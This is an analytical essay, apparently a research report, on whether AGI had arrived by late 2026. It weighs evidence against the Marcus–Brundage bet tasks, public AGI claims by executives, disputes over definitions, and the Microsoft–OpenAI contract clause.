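Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a case that is harder to check. One of its staff asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to reproduce an interactive website for a complex economic model. The site ran, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that it was unusable. Factual errors are hard to catch because a program that displays the wrong tax rate, for example, still runs, so the person checking it has to know the right rate. The writer put the chance that an AI would succeed on the first try at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

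No test can prove that a program has no bugs. A program that fails one time in a hundred still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 randomly chosen uses without failing.

This is why Manifold requires only that the program have no more bugs than a human programmer would leave. It also accepts a system that can build a website or a data library but can't write highly secure code or an efficient compiler. The task is arguably met already by Manifold's criteria, since systems that can handle much longer jobs should be able to write an ordinary 10,000-line program about as well as a person would. It is still unmet under the wording that Marcus and Brundage agreed on.

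In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 95% chance of writing reliable, bug-free code of this length before 2030. The figure is listed beside a related question about working programs of 50,000 lines, LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023), which Metaculus annulled in 2024.

### New video games

This task requires a system to learn the basics of "almost any new video game" within "a few minutes or hours" and then solve original puzzles in it.

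AI systems can now finish long games. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Claude Fable completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, which the author thought was close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. But both games are more than twenty years old, and the models' training data probably included guides to them.

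*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in 2026, is a better test because there is less about it to memorise. An agent using software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. Winning more than half the runs at the lowest difficulty looks like mastering the basics. But people who had worked out how to play the game wrote the software, which is a problem because Marcus and Brundage allow only some tailoring.

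GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features satisfies most of the task's wording, since those games are new and come without instructions. It doesn't establish that the system can play "almost any" game, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and wait for the player to move, while a fast three-dimensional game also demands quick reactions and a sense of space. A lenient panel could judge the task achieved on the present evidence, but a strict one would want to see success on a dozen newly released games of different kinds.

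### Legal briefs and obituaries

A legal brief must be "cogent, persuasive" and written "without hallucinating any cases". Invented cases became notorious in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Products that look up real cases reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested several and found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The versions tested are two years old, so these rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

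Court records can't settle the matter either, because judges write about the invented cases that somebody noticed and don't count the AI-assisted briefs that were sound. Judges also often can't tell which model a lawyer used or whether anyone checked its work.

Invented cases are among the easiest errors to prevent, because a program can look up every citation in a database and reject any that isn't there. Ten person-weeks should be enough to add this check. It would not catch a real case that the brief describes wrongly. The literal wording doesn't count that as a hallucinated case, but a brief that misstates its main precedent is hardly cogent. Whether AI systems can do this task is therefore arguable. The ban on invented cases looks achievable, but judging the quality of the argument requires a blind comparison with briefs by practising lawyers.

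Biographies and obituaries must contain no "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources", so whether a system passes depends on how obvious its errors are. If an obituary makes 40 factual statements and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, about a third of its obituaries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Many of these errors would be minor, such as a wrong year of marriage, but an invented war medal would be obvious to anyone who knew the family.

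How well a system does depends as much on the conditions as on the model. The task is much easier when the system is given a folder of reliable articles and must cite one for each statement than when it writes from memory.

The amendment also requires the quality of *The New York Times*. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence referred to "how poor AI agents' writing still is". This is one writer's opinion about research papers, but the writer thinks AI is advancing faster than they had predicted. An ordinary editor might well accept a short, accurate obituary from a current system with good sources, but it is much less certain that the *Times* would.

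### A meal in an unfamiliar kitchen

Only the 2022 list includes cooking. The machine must be a "competent cook" in "an arbitrary kitchen", and both halves are hard for robots.

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published a trial in which its model, π0.5, controlled two-armed wheeled robots in homes that had not been part of their training. The robots put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and tidied bedrooms, though they did not always succeed. This is progress on the "arbitrary kitchen", because a robot that has only memorised one room can't find the sink in another. But cooking is much harder than clearing up. A cook has to judge when onions are soft, handle hot pans and sharp knives, and get several dishes ready at once.

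Marcus predicted in 2025 that humanoid domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. This test doesn't require a product, but a demonstration would have to take place in kitchens that the company had not chosen or prepared, without remote control. The test counts as unmet until someone publishes such a trial in which the robots make meals, even if "competent" only means being able to make an omelette and a salad.

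### Pulitzers, Oscars and Nobels

There is little evidence on long creative work, and most of it is discouraging. Planned Obsolescence had forecast a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could turn a one-paragraph request into a first-rate text adventure with at least ten hours of play. In August the author judged that this had clearly not happened, although two AI models had done much of the scoring. Like a novel, an interactive story of that length has to keep its plot and characters interesting for hours.

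The task requires "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", so a novel alone would not be enough. Prize-winning non-fiction usually depends on interviews, archives and months of persuading people to talk. A system would have to do that reporting itself, or choose a subject that needs none, because the terms allow "little or no human involvement".

A screenplay is shorter and needs no reporting, so the Oscar task is the most likely of the three to be met first. About ten screenplays a year receive Oscar nominations. Experienced script readers could rank an AI's screenplay among nominated and rejected ones without knowing which was which. Until an AI's work does well in a comparison like that, the Oscar and Pulitzer tasks remain unmet on either reading.

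Progress in scientific discovery is faster. By August 2026, Planned Obsolescence had counted more than a dozen open questions in mathematics for which AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples. OpenAI had forecast only "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, so progress in mathematics may already be ahead of that forecast.

The bet, however, asks for "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". A panel would first have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here, since it has no Nobel Prize. Even if it does, solving a famous problem can be a great achievement without being paradigm-shifting, because it may not change how mathematicians work.

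In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 each. Even papers of that quality would rarely meet the "paradigm-shifting" standard, because the *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year and very few of them shift a paradigm. Solving one of the most important open problems could persuade some judges that a discovery was of Nobel calibre, but it would not prove that the discovery was paradigm-shifting.

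### Where the counts stand

In the table, "yes" under the lenient reading means that a reasonable panel could infer success from the evidence so far. The film and novel verdicts are based on tests of whole films and books. The best published AI score on the film tests is well below people's scores, but AI systems can probably do the novel task.

| Item | 2022 tests | 2024 bet | Strict | Lenient | What is missing |
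|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | ✓ | ✓ | No | No | Scores near those of attentive viewers, and evidence on jokes |
| Novel | ✓ | ✓ | No | Yes | A current model tested on new, whole novels |
| Kitchen | ✓ | | No | No | Meals cooked in unprepared homes |
| Code | ✓ | ✓ | No | Yes | Reliable results from a non-expert's description |
| Proofs | ✓ | ✓ | No | Yes | 20 out of 20 papers, from different areas |
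| Biographies and obituaries | | ✓ | No | Yes | Newspaper-quality writing, checked for inventions |
| New video games | | ✓ | No | Yes | Newly released games of many kinds |
| Legal briefs | | ✓ | No | Yes | A blind comparison with lawyers' briefs |
| Pulitzer-caliber books | | ✓ | No | No | Fiction and reported non-fiction at that level |
| Oscar-caliber screenplays | | ✓ | No | No | A blind ranking against nominated scripts |
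| Nobel-caliber discoveries | | ✓ | No | No | A discovery that changes how a field works |
| **Total** | **5** | **10** | **0 and 0** | **3 of 5; 6 of 10** | |

The strict count of zero probably understates what systems can do, because for most rows nobody has run the trial needed for a strict pass. With the computing and labour that the bet allows, several lenient passes might become strict ones within months.

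On the lenient count, AI systems pass three of the five tasks in the 2022 bet, which is the number Musk needed. A generous judge could therefore say that his side has already met the threshold, before the 2029 deadline. However, a single system has to pass all three, and the evidence on novels, code and proofs comes from several models. Brundage needs eight passes, and an equally lenient count would leave him two short. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's 2022 predictions would be proved wrong before 2030, but gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning.

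For Brundage to win, AI systems would need to do all six of the arguable tasks and two more by the end of 2027, most likely the film task and one of the three prize-level tasks.

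## Why do experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived?

Even a lenient judge would find that AI systems are two tasks short of what Brundage needs to win his bet. Several prominent people have nevertheless said that AGI is already here, but only some of them explained what they meant by AGI.

| Date | Who | Claim | Definition or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | AGI is already here | Competence at nearly any measurable task that people do with information and can put into words |
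| February 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Current systems have general intelligence | The kinds of evidence we accept for people, up to expert level |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Building a company worth more than $1 billion, even briefly |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" | None |
| 6 September 2026 | Jensen Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None |
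| September 2026 | Forrester, a consultancy | AGI is here but "barely competent" | Its own, from August 2025 |

### Claims before Astra

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI had arrived partly because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Davis and Marcus replied that the pair had fitted their definition to whatever existing systems could do, and that the systems still did not meet it. Marcus's examples of tasks they failed were writing a biography without making things up and playing chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves. These failures show that the models were unreliable, but a definition that says "pretty much any" task allows for some exceptions.

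When Agüera y Arcas restated his view to Musser in September 2026, he suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The studies of aphasia show that this isn't true of people. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate. That may explain how a program trained to predict words became general, but it doesn't settle how well a general machine has to perform.

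Chen and colleagues made a more demanding case in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their conclusion that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". According to Erika Johnson, they judge machines as we judge people, by gathering increasingly strong evidence. The evidence starts with basic literacy and adequate conversation. Expert-level evidence includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They say the best language models already meet both levels.

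Huang made his claim in March in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, Fridman's test for AGI was whether a system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said AGI had already arrived, relying on the literal wording of the test, which did not require the company to last. He did not name any company that had met the test, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

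He had used a different standard in 2023. HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* ("Artificial general intelligence has arrived") reports that he then described AGI as software that does reasonably well on tests approximating normal human intelligence, and expected it to arrive within five years.

### Astra and the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that in a couple of years people might decide AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim rather than a measurement. He points out that the first smartphone began an era although it lacked many features of today's phones. On this reading, nobody can check Brockman's claim yet, and the answer will depend on what people mean by AGI by then.

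Around the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI". It also says that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans", but that phrase comes from a different OpenAI statement, which Marcus dates to February 2023. The AGI Society found that Brockman had not specified a definition.

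Huang's post three days later was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data-centre builder Crusoe. Lochmiller had called Abilene in Texas, where Crusoe built a campus for OpenAI, "the birthplace of AGI".

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, had already answered Brockman. He called Astra a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had advocated for years. But he did not accept its success at those games as proof of AGI, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended, real-world work. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

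After Huang's post, Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) ("Jensen Huang says OpenAI's Astra marks the arrival"). This is compatible with his earlier remark, which was about demonstrated success. He did not assess Astra task by task in either comment.

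### Did Marcus choose a harder test?

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says that Marcus helped write the definition based on ten human abilities, but answered Huang with the ten tasks instead, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

The order of events weakens this charge. Marcus and Brundage published their tasks in December 2024, and the definition based on human abilities appeared in 2025, so Marcus went back to an older list. He could also have reached the same verdict with the newer definition, which requires full marks for long-term memory. Forrester itself acknowledges that Astra loses what it learns when a run ends.

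Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard for the purpose. By citing the list against Huang, Marcus can show that one kind of strong evidence for AGI is missing, but not that Astra isn't AGI. Journalists also confuse the two standards. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a concrete illustration of what a well-educated adult can do, but very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

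Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But it said the first stage, "competent AGI", would work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could therefore reach that stage without the breadth that "general" usually implies. Forrester also sells the report containing the definition.

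### Since September 2026

No leading researcher or executive appears to have made a comparable declaration between October and early December, although AI systems produced remarkable results in that time. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat judged that this was "not yet" the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, because human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results. But it added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

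The change of word doesn't remove the problem, since two people can disagree about which threshold this was. The results were also uneven. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi celebrated the proof but also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Someone who judges AGI by its greatest achievements will be more impressed by that month than someone who judges it by its weakest ability.

### Disputes about the facts

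Some disagreements are about what the systems can do, and better tests could settle them. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the rate at which Astra makes things up was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests and 51% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

Two testers can report different error rates for the same model and both be correct if they count differently. Suppose a model gets 918 of 1,000 questions right, answers 42 wrongly and declines to answer 40. Its errors are 4.2% of all the questions, but 51% of the 82 that it did not answer correctly. The first figure is useful for judging how often the model will give a wrong answer, and the second for judging whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

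People can also credit one system with another's work. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found it and Astra only helped formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

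Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra fails at some trivial tasks an eight-year-old can do. This prediction can be tested, but he did not name any such tasks, so a fair test would first need a list of them and a rule on whether tasks that require a body count.

### Disputes about the definition

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published a study of GPT-4 and called the model an early, incomplete version of AGI. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but not about whether that counted as general intelligence.

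The exchange in Nature was about a similar point. Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from performance, as people do with each other. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that different processes can produce the same performance. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this with photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that they could reason about people.

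Their more relevant example compares how humans and language models assessed the reliability of news sources. The assessments often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

This is good evidence of a difference, though the difference is partly one of performance, because a test that rewarded well-judged caution would have detected it. Block's lookup table raised the question of whether it also matters how a machine works. That question would remain only for a machine that matched people under every condition, and more test scores could not settle it.

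### Does general intelligence exist at all?

Some critics think the term AGI doesn't refer to anything. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She thinks minds have many different abilities, some of which work against each other. For example, exploring new possibilities conflicts with making efficient use of what one already knows.

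Gopnik and her colleagues tested preschool children and adults with a machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it. In one version, it needed two particular blocks together. The children worked out this unusual rule more readily than the adults, who tended to assume that single blocks were responsible. The adults knew more about how machines normally work, which made them slower to consider an exception. A single score for intelligence would hide this trade-off between prior knowledge and openness to unusual rules.

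The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection in a 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson. He found most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't say what "smarter" means, while the power to solve any problem is closer to magic. Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful way to compare cars but doesn't explain how a car moves.

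Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised. In December 2025 he supported this with a calculation about vision. If a task has *n* on-or-off inputs, they can form 2ⁿ combinations. Each task assigns a yes or no to every combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible tasks. Three inputs give 8 combinations and 2⁸, or 256, possible tasks.

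LeCun took the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres as the inputs, which gives 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. He assumed that a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits. Such a brain has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) configurations, so it can perform at most that many of the tasks. This exponent has 16 digits, compared with more than 300,000 digits in the exponent for the number of tasks. The share of tasks that any such brain could perform is therefore almost zero.

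Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but Hassabis argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis has the stronger argument here. Nearly all of LeCun's possible tasks are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want a mind to learn. People can fail at these tasks and still be general across the far smaller range of tasks that matter to them. LeCun himself said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, because he objects to calling human-level intelligence "general".

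The same reply partly answers Gopnik. A family doctor is a generalist even though she is worse at surgery than a surgeon, so trade-offs between abilities don't make the word "general" meaningless, though they do make it misleading to reduce intelligence to one number. Pinker's complaint about circularity applies to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but not to a definition that names the tasks and the people used for comparison. All three critics therefore give good reasons to replace "is it AGI?" with more specific questions, but none shows that those questions have no answers.

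### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disputing some concepts, such as democracy and art, and that confusion isn't the reason. He called these concepts "essentially contested". For example, two people may agree that a country holds honest elections and that rich donors choose most of the candidates, but disagree about whether it is a democracy. Calling a country a democracy praises it as well as describing it, and the two people value different things.

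Aguilera Briones argues that "general intelligence" shares several features with Gallie's examples: it expresses approval, has many parts, and changes as new cases appear. Rival users know that others dispute the term, and they use the dispute to their own advantage. A company that wins the argument gets credit for a historic achievement, while a researcher who prefers another approach can say the real achievement is still to come. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call their own term, "True Intelligence", "a flag planted in contested territory" and admit it implies that other systems are not truly intelligent.

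The argument explains why each new benchmark result has failed to end the dispute. It is less convincing as a reason to think the dispute can never end, because AGI is also a technical term, and specialists sometimes settle the meaning of technical terms by decision. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some planetary scientists still object, but textbooks now list eight planets. No organisation has that kind of authority over "AGI". Still, people on all sides agree that a pocket calculator doesn't qualify, so the dispute doesn't make every use of the term equally good.

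### Ways to settle a claim anyway

The 2026 proposals mostly try to judge a particular claim about AGI without first agreeing on what AGI means. Aguilera Briones's method checks a claim against each family of definitions, which shows what people disagree about, but someone who needs a single yes or no still has to choose a definition.

The AGI Society took a similar approach to Astra, comparing its results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The evidence has gaps, and the AGI Society had to rely on earlier GPT models for Turing's own game and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain.

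Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates should rise. He told Roytburg that, as a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be close to 10%.

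Real interest rates are nowhere near that level. They have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Halperin says Astra added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major AI releases.

An advantage of this test is that investors lose money if they are wrong, and a company can't easily raise interest rates by announcing AGI. But the test measures expected growth, not intelligence. If a machine matched people at everything but governments restricted its use, rates might hardly move.

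### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology in return. According to OpenAI's published description, these rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was supposed to prevent a single company from controlling a technology meant to benefit everyone. It also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had arrived.

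In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had tied their definition of AGI to profit. Marcus described them as considering such a definition, while other press accounts said they had agreed on it in 2023. In those accounts, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could earn about $100 billion in total profits for its early investors. The companies had not published the terms.

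A profit threshold is a poor measure of intelligence, since the iPhone earns large profits without being intelligent, but it makes sense in a contract. Accountants can estimate profits far more easily than a board can judge whether a system is generally intelligent. The threshold also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and could not plausibly claim to be near it.

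OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

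A further revision in April 2026 removed most of the terms that still depended on the word "AGI", in effect replacing a definition with fixed dates. The revenue payments now run until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Brockman's welcome of the AGI era five months later does not appear to have directly affected these payments.

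### Who gains from the dispute?

Critics often say that the vagueness of the term "AGI" helps people raise money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects the term to OpenAI's funding, including Microsoft's $10 billion partnership of January 2023 and a round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. A company that promises AGI without defining it can attract investment with the most ambitious interpretation and later claim success under a more modest one.

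This practice is older than OpenAI. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that John McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name was meant to secure funding and did not define intelligence. Vagueness can also help researchers cooperate, as it did with the name AGI, so evidence that a vague term attracts money doesn't show that anyone keeps it vague for that purpose.

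Huang's financial interest is easier to identify. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and expects to supply the 400,000 chips he mentioned. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion. But on the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares rose 15% at CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI. Many things move share prices, so this is weak evidence either way. Huang's stake in the answer is a good reason to ask him for a definition, but it doesn't make his claim false.

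Commercial interest doesn't fully determine what insiders say, either. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising the industry, and he asks readers to pay for his newsletter. LeCun left Meta to start a company pursuing an alternative to large language models. Sceptics can also benefit from vagueness, because they can raise an unwritten standard whenever a machine comes close to meeting it.

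Much less money is involved in Marcus's case, and he has made it harder to change his position later by publishing dated lists of tasks and betting on one of them. Huang's September post doesn't commit him in the same way, because no future failure by Astra could contradict it.
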